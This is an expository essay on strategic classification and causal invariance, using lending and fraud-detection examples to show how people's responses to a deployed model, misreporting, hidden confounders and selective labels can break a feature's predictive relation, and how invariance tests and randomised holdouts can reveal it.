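Suppose a lender predicts repayment from income and records income accurately. Half of the applicants have high incomes and repay 95% of the time, while the other half repay 70% of the time. Once the lender rewards high incomes, 40% of the low earners find better-paid work. If income explains the whole gap in repayment, this is a covariate shift like the one from safety equipment, and overall repayment rises from 82.5% to 87.5%. The distribution of income among people who repay does change, with the share of high earners rising from 58% to 76%.

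Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) make the general argument in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect contains no information about how common each value of the cause is. If some values of the cause become more or less common, an analyst therefore has no reason to expect the mechanism to change. Their example is gene splicing, where the basic machinery may be the same in different species although the genomes differ. They find the assumption plausible for natural mechanisms, but it needs more defence for loan repayment, which depends partly on what borrowers decide.

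A stable relation also doesn't guarantee that the fitted model stays accurate. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a model trained on limited data may be a simple function that fits well only where the training data were dense. Actors can then move to feature values where it fits badly. In simulations with a non-linear outcome, Kühne and colleagues found that the actor shifted the features towards values where the fitted model was wrong, and that the problem shrank as the training sample grew.

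### Reports and measurements of a cause

An application form records the income an applicant states, which may differ from her actual income. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, write $X^*$ for the true feature and $X$ for the reported one. In their causal graph, arrows run from $X^*$ to both the outcome and $X$, but no arrow runs from $X$ to the outcome. So stated income is not a cause of repayment, even though actual income is.

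Suppose that 40% of the low earners, instead of finding better work, simply state a high income. The next table compares the two responses.

| | Before | 40% of low earners earn more | 40% of low earners misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants recorded as high earners | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Repayment among recorded high earners | 95% | 95% | 88% |
| Repayment among recorded low earners | 70% | 70% | 70% |
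| Repayment overall | 82.5% | 87.5% | 82.5% |

In the last column, the recorded high earners include 50 true and 20 false ones out of every 100 applicants, so their repayment rate is $(50 \times 0.95 + 20 \times 0.70)/70$, or about 88%. The first row is the same for both responses, so the lender cannot tell which one occurred until it sees the repayments. Past data cannot show which response to expect either, because stated and true income match as long as nobody has a reason to lie.

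Zapzalka and colleagues use the difference in repayment to estimate how much misreporting there is. A genuine change in a feature also changes whatever that feature affects, and a false report does not. Their method compares a dataset from a setting without incentives to misreport with the possibly manipulated one. Leaving out background variables, the formula is

$$P(X^* = 0 \mid X = 1) = \frac{\tau' - \tau}{\delta'}.$$

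The left side is the misreporting rate, the share of recorded high earners who actually earn little. Both $\tau'$ and $\delta'$ are the effect of true income on repayment, measured in the clean data. They differ only in which applicants' background variables the analyst averages over, and here both are 25 percentage points. The gap between the recorded groups in the new data, $\tau$, is 17.9 points. The formula gives $7.1/25$, or two in seven, which is correct because 20 of the 70 recorded high earners misreported.

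The method assumes that no unmeasured variable affects both income and repayment, that income has the same effect in both datasets, and that the misreporters are a random sample of the low earners. The last assumption may often be false. If the low earners who lie repay 80% of the time, the honest ones repay only 63% of the time, since the group's average is 70%. The gap between the recorded groups then widens to 27 points, and the formula returns a misreporting rate of about minus 10%.

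Zapzalka and colleagues developed the method for Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare in which the US government pays private insurers more for sicker enrollees. An insurer can collect more by adding diagnosis codes for illnesses that enrollees do not have, which is called upcoding. Zapzalka and colleagues cite an estimate of \$50 billion in resulting overpayments. Clean data are available because the government covers other patients directly, and nobody gains from inflating their codes. Many misreporting problems have no such comparison group, but data from before the model's deployment can be used instead.

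### Hidden causes

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, study a graph in which a hidden variable $U$ affects both the outcome and a spurious feature. In their loan example, income may cause repayment, while education predicts repayment only because socioeconomic status influences both. Education is therefore like car colour in the insurance example. An applicant who takes a course to improve her score does not change her socioeconomic status, so education predicts repayment less well as more applicants do this.

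Kühne and colleagues describe "piggybacking" in consumer credit, in which a company charges a fee to add an applicant as an authorised user of a stranger's old, well-kept credit card account. The applicant never receives a card, but the account's good history appears in her credit record. She handles her own debts as before. Old, well-kept accounts predicted repayment because the people who held them had usually kept them well themselves.

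A hidden variable can also distort the estimated effect of a true cause. Suppose that 60% of careless borrowers without a steady job repay, that a steady job adds 20 percentage points, and that being careful adds 15. Half of all borrowers are careful, and 80% of careful borrowers have steady jobs, compared with 20% of careless ones. The lender does not record carefulness. It sees that 92% of borrowers with steady jobs repay, compared with 63% of those without. The job itself accounts for only 20 points of this 29-point gap, and the other 9 arise because borrowers with steady jobs are more often careful.

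Half of the borrowers without steady jobs now find one, careful and careless alike. The repayment rate among those who find one rises from 63% to 83%, but the lender expected 92%. Repayment in the whole steady-job group drops to 89%. Everyone's response was an improvement and the feature was a true cause, yet the outcome's dependence on it changed. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) proposes a model in which the new outcome depends on the person's new causal features and her unchanged $u$. The 92% was an average over the $u$ of people who already had steady jobs, and the distribution of $u$ is different among the newcomers.

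Recording carefulness would solve the problem, since each combination of job and carefulness still has its old repayment rate. Without it, no choice among the recorded features is certain to help. Kühne and colleagues give this as a case where the graph allows no invariant set, because actors can change a feature that causes the outcome, and a hidden variable affects both the feature and the outcome. Even the empty set fails, because more people now repay.

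### Changes to the outcome's own mechanism

In the cases so far, the equation for $Y$ does not change, which Kühne and colleagues also assume in their game. The driver who cuts his unrecorded mileage when his premium rises breaks this assumption. The decision-maker can also break it without the actor's involvement.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, describe a lender that charges more to borrowers it considers risky. The higher interest makes default likelier. Their graph has an arrow from the features to the outcome and a second path that runs from the features to the prediction $\hat Y$ and from there to the outcome. In the simplest version, the expected outcome is

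$$g_1(X) + \alpha \hat Y,$$

where $g_1(X)$ is the part that does not depend on the prediction, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the prediction's effect.

In a group of borrowers for whom $g_1$ is 15% and $\alpha$ is 0.25, a model that predicts a 20% default rate will look accurate, because $15 + 0.25 \times 20 = 20$. If a new model predicts 8% for the same group, the borrowers are charged less interest and 17% default, even though none of their features have changed. The 20% in the old records was the default rate for borrowers with these features at the interest rate set using the old model.

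Suppose an analyst learns the best predictor from data collected under one model, and the lender then deploys another. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the predictor's average squared error rises by exactly $\alpha^2$ times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. In the example, the predictions differ by 12 points and the old default rate is wrong by $0.25 \times 12 = 3$ points. If every past region used the same scoring model, the relation between features and default could be identical in all of them and still change when the model changes.

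In this case the distribution of the features stays fixed and the outcome's dependence on them changes, whereas the usual theory of strategic behaviour assumes the reverse. An invariant set exists, but it has to include the prediction itself. Given $X$ and $\hat Y$, the outcome's distribution is the same whichever model produced $\hat Y$. To use that set, the lender must have stored its past predictions. It must also be able to separate the effect of $\hat Y$ from that of $X$, which is difficult because a fixed scoring formula always gives the same prediction for the same features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which this is possible: the model adds some randomness to its predictions; it sorts people into a few classes, such as interest bands, so that nearly identical borrowers on either side of a cut-off pay different rates; or its predictions depend on the features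 in a more complicated way than the outcome does.

### Effects of the outcome

Reading a handwritten digit means inferring a cause from its effect. As Schölkopf and colleagues describe it, a person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the hand movements and then the image. Similarly, a decision to commit fraud produces the traces that the fraud leaves.

Suppose 10% of transactions are fraudulent, and a certain trace appears in 80% of frauds and 10% of honest transactions. By Bayes' rule the chance of fraud given the trace is

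$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 47\%.$$

If the trace is absent, the chance of fraud is 2.4%. A fraud team that finds a 47% chance of fraud given the trace in every past region has a feature that passes an invariance test and predicts well. The team starts to block transactions with the trace. Fraudsters learn which behaviour leaves it and cut its frequency in their transactions from 80% to 20%. The chance of fraud given the trace drops to $0.02/0.11$, or 18%, and the chance without it rises from 2.4% to 9%, close to the overall rate. The only input that changed is the trace's frequency in fraudulent transactions, which the fraudsters controlled from the start.

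If the fraudsters reduce the trace to 5% of their transactions, below its frequency among honest customers, only 5.3% of transactions with the trace are fraudulent, so the trace becomes weak evidence of honesty. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, call a feature "label-flipping" when its correlation with the label reverses between the old data and the new.

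### Causal and anticausal invariance

The chance of fraud given the trace can fall from 47% to 30% even if no fraudster hides anything. This happens in a region where 5% of transactions are fraudulent and the trace is as common as before in each class. Schölkopf and colleagues expect such a change whenever the features are effects of the outcome, because $P(X \mid Y)$ is the mechanism and doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, while $P(Y \mid X)$ does. IRM and ICP would therefore reject the trace if the regions had different fraud rates, although fraud produces the trace in the same way in all of them.

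A second family of methods looks for the reverse relation, features or combinations of features that have the same distribution within each class in every environment. Wu and colleagues call these conditionally invariant components. The conditional invariant penalty, an existing method they build on, penalizes a model during training when these within-class distributions differ between environments. The trace has the same within-class distribution in both the 10% and the 5% region, so the analyst can correct for the new fraud rate without labels from the new region. The trace appears in a share $0.8p + 0.1(1-p)$ of transactions, where $p$ is the fraud rate, so an observed share of 13.5% means that $p$ is 5%.

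*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, by Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), shows that using the wrong kind of invariance can do harm. They consider a variable $Z$ that should have no influence on the prediction, such as the sentiment of a product review when the task is to predict whether readers will find it helpful. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if its output would be the same had $Z$ been different. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that ordinary data can check:

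- If the features are effects of the outcome, the predictions must be independent of $Z$ within each outcome class.
- If the features cause the outcome and a hidden common cause links $Z$ with the outcome, the predictions must be independent of $Z$ overall.

Even when the features cause the outcome, the within-class condition applies if $Z$ and the outcome are linked because of how records got into the dataset and a further assumption holds. The causal direction alone therefore doesn't determine which condition applies.

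The two conditions conflict when, for example, $Z$ is the country of a transaction and the fraud rate is 20% in one country and 5% in the other. If the trace is equally common in both countries among fraudulent transactions, and also among legitimate ones, a model that flags the trace will flag 24% of transactions in the first country and 13.5% in the second. The model satisfies the within-class condition but violates the overall one. A penalty that enforces equal flagging in both countries would push the model to ignore the trace, even though it is a useful feature.

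Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews with BERT, a pretrained language model. In the causal task, the model predicted whether readers would rate a review as helpful, which they decide after reading it. In the anticausal task, it predicted from the text whether the product had the tag "Clothing", since the product affects what reviewers write. They created a link between sentiment and the label in the training data and varied its strength in the test data. In the causal task, the model without a penalty did worse than chance when the link was strongly reversed. In each task, the penalty that matched the causal structure gave the best results. In the anticausal task, the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, although it was meant to make them less sensitive.

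Evasion breaks both invariances. When the fraudsters cut the share of fraudulent transactions with the trace from 80% to 20%, they changed $P(X \mid Y)$ directly, and $P(Y \mid X)$ changed as a result. Correcting for a new fraud rate now makes matters worse. The trace appears in 11% of all transactions, so an analyst who still assumes the share is 80% estimates the fraud rate $p$ at 1.4%, when it is still 10%. After the correction, the model gives a transaction without the trace a 0.3% chance of being fraudulent, when the true figure is 9%.

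The assumptions behind the guarantees exclude this case. Veitch and colleagues hold the causal relations and the overall frequency of the outcome fixed across domains, and let only the non-causal link between $Z$ and the outcome vary. Wu and colleagues let each environment have its own function from labels to features, so their framework can describe evasion. But the conditional invariant penalty is computed only on the old environments, and they "hope" that features invariant across those will also be invariant in the new one. That hope is reasonable when hospitals differ in their equipment, but in fraud detection the team's model gives people a reason to change the features it relies on.

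The distribution of features given outcome can stay the same under one kind of response, deterrence. If half of the fraudsters give up and the rest behave as before, the trace still appears in 80% of frauds and the correction works. This requires that the remaining fraudsters leave the trace as often as those who gave up did. If the careless ones give up first, the trace becomes rarer among frauds even though no fraudster has changed methods.

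### Lending and fraud

The advice to predict from causes suits lending better because repayment happens after the lender decides. Income, existing debts and employment come before repayment and plausibly affect it. If applicants respond by earning more or borrowing less elsewhere, the lender's model can stay accurate and its losses may fall. False statements and hidden variables are still problems, and a credit record mixes causes of repayment with signs of unmeasured habits.

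In fraud, most of what the bank can see, such as the amount, timing, device and recipient, results from the decision to commit it. The causes of that decision, such as the fraudster's debts or his access to stolen card numbers, are rarely in the transaction log. If the log contains no causes, a model restricted to causes predicts a 10% chance of fraud for every transaction. Its average squared error is 0.090, however the fraudsters change their traces. The model that uses the trace has an error of 0.062 before the evasion and 0.102 after it. Even if it used the new rates, its error would only fall to 0.089, so the trace has lost most of its predictive value.

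Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) argue in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that most machine learning tasks infer causes from effects, and they relate this to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to make a classifier fail. Inferring causes from effects is much safer with handwriting than with fraud, because a fraudster wants to hide his intention. People who write a 7 usually want others to read it as a 7, so they have no reason to change how their intention produces the image.

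A fraud team therefore has to use effects of fraud, specifically those that fraudsters cannot alter. Wu and colleagues observe that conditionally invariant components arise naturally from undisturbed effects of the label. A fraudster can choose the size and hour of a transfer almost freely, but the money has to reach an account from which the fraudster or an accomplice can withdraw it. Both kinds of feature may have been stable in past data, so the team has to know what a fraudster must do to profit in order to tell them apart.

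## What an invariance test shows before and after deployment

An invariance test checks whether the outcome's distribution, given a feature set $S$, is the same in all the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$. The decision-maker also needs it to be the same in $e^*(f)$, the environment that actors will bring about in response to the model $f$. More records make the result for $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ more precise, but even unlimited training data can't establish that the invariance extends to $e^*(f)$. That knowledge has to come from outside the data. Kühne and colleagues therefore treat the predictors they learn from several past environments as proxies for the one they would build from a known causal graph.

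In two constructed examples, a predictor satisfies an invariance criterion in training and fails afterwards. In one, a different loss function would have exposed the fault. In the other, the predictor satisfies four separate criteria.

### A rule that stays best while the probabilities drift

In the first example, all variables are 0 or 1 and the environments are numbered. In environment $e$, the cause $X_1$ equals 1 with probability $e/10$. The outcome $Y$ equals 1 with probability 75% if $X_1 = 1$ and 25% if $X_1 = 0$. The effect $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ that is flipped with probability $e/10$. The analyst trains the model on environments 1, 2 and 3 and later uses it in environment 8.

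| | $e=1$ | $e=2$ | $e=3$ | $e=8$ (later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when predicting from $X_1$ | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy when predicting from $X_2$ | 90% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Chance that $Y=1$ if $X_2=1$ | 79% | 68% | 61% | 32% |
| Chance that $Y=1$ if $X_2=0$ | 5% | 12% | 22% | 88% |

IRM requires a single final step that is best in every training environment. If the analyst uses 0–1 loss, which counts wrong classifications, the best final step is to predict the more likely class. For $X_2$, that means predicting 1 when $X_2 = 1$ and 0 when $X_2 = 0$. This rule is best in all three training environments because the chances in the table stay on the same side of 50%, so IRM accepts $X_2$ as invariant. It also accepts $X_1$, but picks $X_2$ because $X_2$ has the higher average accuracy in training, 80% against 75%.

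Kühne and colleagues point out that a proper scoring loss would fix this. Such a loss, for example the squared difference between the outcome and the predicted probability, is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true probability. The best prediction for $X_2 = 1$ is then 0.79 in the first environment, 0.68 in the second and 0.61 in the third, so no final step is best in all three and IRM rejects $X_2$. The best predictions from $X_1$ are 0.75 and 0.25 in every environment. A lender that counts only wrong approvals and refusals has the same problem as 0–1 loss, because it can miss a large change in a default rate that stays on the same side of the cut-off.

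The repair works because the error rate of $X_2$ already varied in training. If $X_2$ had been wrong 10% of the time in all three environments, the outcome's distribution given both features would have been the same in each, and IRM would have accepted the pair under any loss. The most accurate rule would have followed $X_2$ and been right 90% of the time. If actors then changed $X_2$ so that it was wrong 80% of the time, accuracy would still fall to 20%.

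### A difference of two features

The second example has continuous variables. In the training environments,

$$Y \leftarrow \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_1 \leftarrow d + Y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow d + \varepsilon_2,$$

where the noise terms are independent and standard normal, and $d$ is a shift that differs between environments. One can picture $X_1$ as the amount of unusual activity on an account, which rises with fraud and with a regional background level $d$, and $X_2$ as a separate reading of that background level.

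Subtracting $X_2$ from $X_1$ removes the shift and leaves $Y + \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$. This difference has variance 3 and covariance 1 with $Y$, so the best prediction from it is $f(X) = (X_1 - X_2)/3$, which has a squared error of $2/3$. Always predicting 0, the mean of $Y$, has a squared error of 1.

In the training environments, $f$ meets four criteria. The distribution of the outcome given the prediction is the same in every environment, which implies IRM's condition. The distribution of the predictions and the distribution of the residuals also stay the same across environments, as does the average error, which is V-REx's criterion. More environments of this kind would not expose a problem, because $d$ cancels whatever its value.

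Now suppose an actor replaces $X_1$ with standard normal noise unrelated to $Y$ and leaves $X_2$ alone. The shift no longer cancels. The prediction contains no information about $Y$, and its own variation adds to the error, which becomes

$$1 + \frac{2 + d^2}{9}.$$

At $d = 3$ the error is about 2.2, more than twice the error from predicting the mean. The average prediction falls from 0 to $-1$, so an actor who wants a low score has a reason to make the change. At $d = -1$ the same change would raise the average prediction to $1/3$, so the actor would leave $X_1$ as it is and the error would stay at $2/3$.

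Testing feature sets instead of a finished predictor would have caught this. If the analyst knows $d$, the best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ is $(X_1 - d)/2$, which varies with the environment, and adding $X_2$ doesn't help. With enough data, the test rejects every set that contains $X_1$. Only the empty set and $\{X_2\}$ pass, and both lead to predicting the mean. This protects the decision-maker against an error of 2.2 but gives up the chance of an error of $2/3$, which is a bad choice if nobody can change $X_1$ separately. Kühne and colleagues accept that a method built on functions of the features can be better when the possible interventions belong to a known class, and they mention anchor regression, which has the lowest worst-case error for a specific class of bounded shifts. To use such a method in fraud detection, the team would have to be confident that fraudsters cannot alter the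 activity on an account without also altering the background level.

### Treating the deployment as an environment

Once the model is deployed, the analyst has records from $D(f)$ and can test the relation of interest directly. The test is again whether $Y \perp E \mid X_S$, where $E$ is now 0 for records from before deployment and 1 for records from after it. This test is statistically harder than it looks.

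Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that when the features in $S$ are continuous, a test that wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution that satisfies the independence also rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution that violates it. Their result covers the comparison of two conditional distributions, as is needed here. For example, no two applicants have exactly the same income, so the analyst has to compare applicants with similar incomes and assume that repayment changes smoothly with income. Without such an assumption, a difference between the two periods could always be due to the small differences in income.

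The theorem does not apply if the features take only a few values. An analyst could sort incomes into bands and compare repayment within each band, but actors can change the result of this comparison too. If a lender rewards incomes above a threshold, applicants may work just enough to cross it. The band above the threshold then contains more people near its lower end, so its average repayment falls, even if repayment at each exact income is unchanged.

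The alternative is to assume something about the regressions, as Shah and Peters do with their generalised covariance measure. For deployment data, the analyst predicts $Y$ from $X_S$, predicts $E$ from $X_S$, multiplies the two residuals for each record and tests whether the average product is zero. The test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. Kühne and colleagues include it in their list of tests for yes-or-no outcomes, along with three others that check whether the average residual differs between environments, whether knowing $E$ improves the prediction of $Y$, and whether knowing $Y$ improves the prediction of $E$.

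Tests based on averages can understate a change that has opposite effects in different groups, and evasion tends to produce such changes. In the earlier example, fraudsters cut the frequency of a trace in their transactions from 80% to 20%. The chance of fraud fell by 29 percentage points for transactions with the trace and rose by almost 7 for the others. The old model's average prediction becomes 7.3%, against an actual fraud rate of 10%, so its average residual is only 2.7 points, smaller than the error that a separate test of either group would show.

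### Few environments and the passage of time

A small change is hard to detect even within one group. Suppose 95% of recorded high earners repaid before deployment. If misreporting lowers this to 88%, about 250 records from each period give an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% level. If only 8% of the recorded high earners misreport, the rate falls to 93%, and an 80% chance of detection requires about 2,200 records from each period. With 250, the test would miss this smaller drop about 85% of the time. Repayment also takes months or years to observe, so the lender may have replaced the model before enough records accumulate.

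Environments can also be in short supply, and more records do not help with this, because a deployment is a single environment however many applicants it covers. Suppose the repayment rate in a group varies from year to year, for reasons unrelated to any model, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two years then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a drop of 3 points after a deployment is unremarkable. A test that treats 10,000 records from each year as independent draws would reject invariance in most years, even if the lender had changed nothing.

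The label $E$ also confounds deployment with time. A recession that starts in the month of deployment changes repayment directly, and the test cannot distinguish its effect from that of gaming. The test can also miss gaming. If misreporting lowers repayment by 2 points while a stronger economy raises it by 2, the relation looks stable.

Randomly assigning each applicant to the old or new model during the same period keeps changes over time from biasing the comparison. It may also remove the difference in how people respond to the two models, because applicants react to the rule they believe they face, and one who doesn't know which model will score her reacts to some mixture of the two. Assigning whole regions lets people learn their region's rule, but leaves few units to compare. If three of six regions get the new model, there are 20 ways to choose the three, so a test that compares the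 actual choice with all the possible ones can't produce a p-value below 5%.

Hidden common causes can also lead to a rejection without any gaming, as in the earlier example where borrowers who found steady jobs lowered the repayment rate of the steady-job group. A rejection may also mean that the analyst's causal graph is wrong. In a laboratory experiment with light sensors by Kühne and colleagues, tests on the training data rejected independencies implied by their initial graph. They suspect a hidden influence such as background lighting.

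### Outcomes that exist only for some cases

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan, and a tax office finds out whether a return was false only if it checks. Outcomes like these are called selective labels. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem in machine learning in 2017, and medical statisticians had long studied a related problem, verification bias, which arises when only selected patients receive the definitive test. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the problem, including credit, financial auditing and policing.

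Selection can hide a change in the relation between a feature and the outcome. Suppose the fraud team blocks every transaction with the trace and never learns which of them were fraudulent. When the fraudsters cut back on the trace, the team sees fraud rise from 2.4% to 9% among the transactions it lets through. It doesn't see fraud fall from 47% to 18% among those it blocks, so its records don't show that the share of blocked transactions that come from honest customers has risen from 53% to 82%.

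Selection can also make a stable relation look changed. Suppose half the applicants at a given income have low debts and repay 95% of the time, and the other half have high debts and repay 75% of the time. The old model ignored debt, so the lender approved both groups and 85% repaid. The new model turns down applicants with high debts, so 95% of the approved applicants at that income repay. A test of the set $\{\text{income}\}$ on approved loans will reject invariance, even though no applicant has changed their behavior. The same problem affects any test of a feature set that leaves out something the approval rule depends on.

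Testing all the recorded features together avoids the problem if those features fully explain who gets approved, because approved applicants then repay at the same rate as all applicants with the same features. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, consider this assumption reasonable when a lender follows its scorecards strictly and has documented every change to them. They give manual overrides as a common exception. For instance, loan officers may turn down applicants with good scores because of a county court judgment that is not among the model's features. If a new system ends these overrides, repayment at a given score will drop without any change in applicants' behaviour.

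Even when a rule is perfectly documented, a fixed cut-off produces no outcomes below it, and reweighting the approved cases cannot supply them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard corrections for selection bias often fail in this setting, even when no unrecorded variable is involved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that, without further assumptions, the data do not determine a model's average loss over the whole population.

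*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme case in which nobody responds to the model. Every applicant would repay. A single feature equals $-1$ for 90% of them and $+1$ for the rest, and the model multiplies it by a single nonnegative weight. On complete data the best weight is zero, and the lender approves everyone. But if the lender starts with any positive weight, it approves only the $+1$ group, sees that they all repay, and raises the weight to its maximum when it retrains. It keeps rejecting the other 90%, who would also have repaid. The example depends on a model too simple to express that everyone repays, but a better model would still leave the lender without contradicting records.

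Valdrighi and colleagues propose to bound the missing outcomes by assuming that the repayment rate changes by at most a constant amount per unit of the features. In their lending simulation the constant is 0.15, so if approved applicants at the cut-off repay 80% of the time, applicants half a unit below it would repay between 72.5% and 87.5% of the time. They acknowledge that the constant cannot be identified from approved cases alone when the cut-off is fixed, and in one experiment they estimate it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants. Their main version also assumes that the repayment rate for given features does not depend on the deployed model, so an analyst cannot use its bounds to test that assumption. An extension allows limited dependence but needs a second constant, which also cannot be identified from approved cases.

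### Random decisions and better records

A randomised holdout deals with selection more directly. The decision-maker approves or investigates a small random share of cases, whatever their score, and records what happens. Kozodoi and colleagues had data on randomly approved loans from a micro-lender, and know of only one earlier group of studies with similar data. Most research on rejected applicants has tested its methods on approved ones. Kozodoi and colleagues call this misleading because it overstates how well a scorecard will do on everyone who applies.

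In the fraud example, 11,000 of 100,000 transactions after the evasion have the trace. If the team lets a random 2% of those through, it gets 220 outcomes, about 40 of them frauds. That puts the fraud rate between roughly 13% and 23%, well below the 47% the model still predicts. The other 98% remain blocked, so fraudsters have almost as much reason to hide the trace as before, and the holdout still measures their response to the model. It doesn't remove the effect of changes over time that are unrelated to the model. That requires running an old model alongside the new one.

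For each case, the decision-maker should store the model version, the score, the features as they stood at the time of the decision, any override, and the probability with which the case could have entered the holdout. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues stress recording the score because their methods for separating its effect on the outcome from that of the features require it. If the scores come from a fixed formula, recording them is generally not enough, with exceptions such as scores that only sort people into a few interest bands. Adding a little randomness to the scores separates the two effects. It also means the analyst knows the distribution of the score given the features, which is another case where Shah and Peters say a valid test is possible. This doesn't carry over to features that actors change in response to the model, because the distribution of the model version given those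 features is unknown.

With these records, the analyst can separately test the feature set the model uses, the set believed to be causal, and each of these with the score added. It is best to choose the sets in advance, because testing 20 sets at the 5% level produces one false rejection on average even if all 20 are invariant.

If a rejection survives this, the relation for that set differed between the two groups of records. The set was therefore not invariant over these environments, and later data can't change that. The rejection doesn't show why the relation differed, but the table lists what would help to find out.

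| Possible reason for a rejection | Evidence that would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| Economic conditions changed | Results of the old model over the same months |
| The decision-maker now approves or checks different cases | The random holdout on its own |
| The score itself affected the outcome | Stored scores, ideally with some randomness in them |
| Actors gamed a feature | Checks of the reported values, and an overall outcome rate that has not improved |
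| Actors improved a true cause that shares a hidden cause with the outcome | An overall outcome rate that has improved |

The overall repayment rate helps distinguish gaming from improvement, since both can lower repayment within a group. When low earners misreported their incomes, repayment fell among recorded high earners but not among all applicants. When borrowers found steady jobs, repayment fell in the steady-job group but rose from 77.5% to 82.5% among all borrowers. To measure the overall rate, a lender needs to approve some applicants at random, because its ordinary loans leave out the people it turned down.

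If the test does not reject invariance, the result should come with a confidence interval for the change in each group, so that the reader can tell a stable relation from a test with too few records. Even a narrow interval around zero applies only to the model that was running. If that model gave car colour almost no weight, drivers had no reason to change colour, so a later model that relies on colour needs its own test. People also take time to adapt. Fraudsters may need months to work out which trace the bank blocks, so a test on the first quarter's records can miss a response that starts in the second.

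## When changing a feature also changes the outcome

If income causes repayment, a lender that bases its decisions on income should get predictions that stay accurate when applicants respond, and an applicant who responds by earning more becomes a better borrower. Car colour offers neither advantage. Stable prediction and good incentives can also occur separately. A driver's age affects the risk of an accident, so an insurer can rely on it for prediction, but drivers can't change their age in response to a premium. In the earlier example of borrowers who found steady jobs, every response was an improvement, but the predictions still went wrong because the newcomers were less careful than the people who already had such jobs. A decision-maker can also bring about improvement by rewarding a feature that does not cause the outcome.

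### Improvement as an intervention

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt put a number on the improvement that a classifier $f$ brings about. An actor with features $x$ weighs the benefit of a better score against the cost of changing her features, and moves to the values $\Delta(x, f)$ that suit her best. The improvement is

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_{X := \Delta(x,f)}(\{X = x\})\,\big] - \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

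The first term is the average of the counterfactual outcomes described earlier, one for each person after her own response. The second is the average outcome without any response. If $I(f)$ is positive, Miller and colleagues say that $f$ incentivises improvement, and otherwise that it incentivises gaming. An average like this can hide a good deal. If one borrower in ten responds by earning more and six in ten respond by altering something irrelevant, $I(f)$ is positive although most of the responses are gaming. (They also define the same quantity for people with given features, which is more informative.)

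The running example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or good engineers may contribute more, and the same records can fit both explanations. Favouring contributors raises skill under the first explanation but only produces more contributions under the second.

The main theorem implies that this difficulty is general, because no procedure that works from past data alone can solve every incentive problem. Suppose one could. Given the distribution of the data and the cost of changing each feature, it would return a classifier with $I(f) > 0$ or report that none exists. An analyst who knows which pairs of variables have a direct causal link, but not which variable is the cause, could then use the procedure to find out. For a linked pair $A$ and $B$, she invents a problem in which $B$ is the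 outcome, changing $A$ is free, and changing anything else costs more than an actor could gain from it. If $A$ causes $B$, some classifier can get actors to set $A$ to values that raise $B$, so the procedure returns one. If $B$ causes $A$, changing $A$ does not affect $B$, so the procedure reports that no such classifier exists. Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every causal link. Past data alone cannot do that in general, so no such procedure exists.

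The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect. This holds for a broad class of models but fails if, for example, the change raises the effect for some people, lowers it for others and leaves the average the same. The theorem is also about procedures that work on every problem, while a lender has only one to solve. The lender may already know which way causation runs, since salaries come before repayments. If not, it can vary its rule and see how outcomes change, as a later section discusses. Miller and colleagues say that they have not proved a hardness result, and that incentive design without causal reasoning is unlikely to succeed.

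Knowing the causal graph is still not enough, as another of their examples shows. A feature $X$ causes the outcome $Y$, and $Y$ causes a feature $Z$, with some noise added at each step. The decision-maker rewards only $Z$. If the costs of changing $X$ and $Z$ are separate, actors change only $Z$, so $Y$ does not change. But work on $X$ may make $Z$ easier to change, as learning to program makes it easier to assemble a portfolio of good code. If changes $a_X$ and $a_Z$ have a cost of $0.625\,a_X^2 - 0.75\,a_X a_Z + 0.625\,a_Z^2$, and each unit of $Z$ earns a reward of 1, the actor's best response is to raise $Z$ by 1.25 and $X$ by 0.75, which also raises the outcome by 0.75.

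### Training a classifier to reward improvement

Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, assume that the analyst has the causal knowledge and ask how to train a model with it. They sort features into immutable, improvable and manipulable ones. Immutable features include age. Changing an improvable feature affects the true outcome, while changing a manipulable one does not. They treat features with unknown effects as manipulable. Their example of an improvable feature in lending is education, which Góis and colleagues use as their example of a spurious feature. A lender would have to decide which classification is right for its applicants.

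The training objective is

$$\min_h \; R_M(h) + \lambda\, R_I(h).$$

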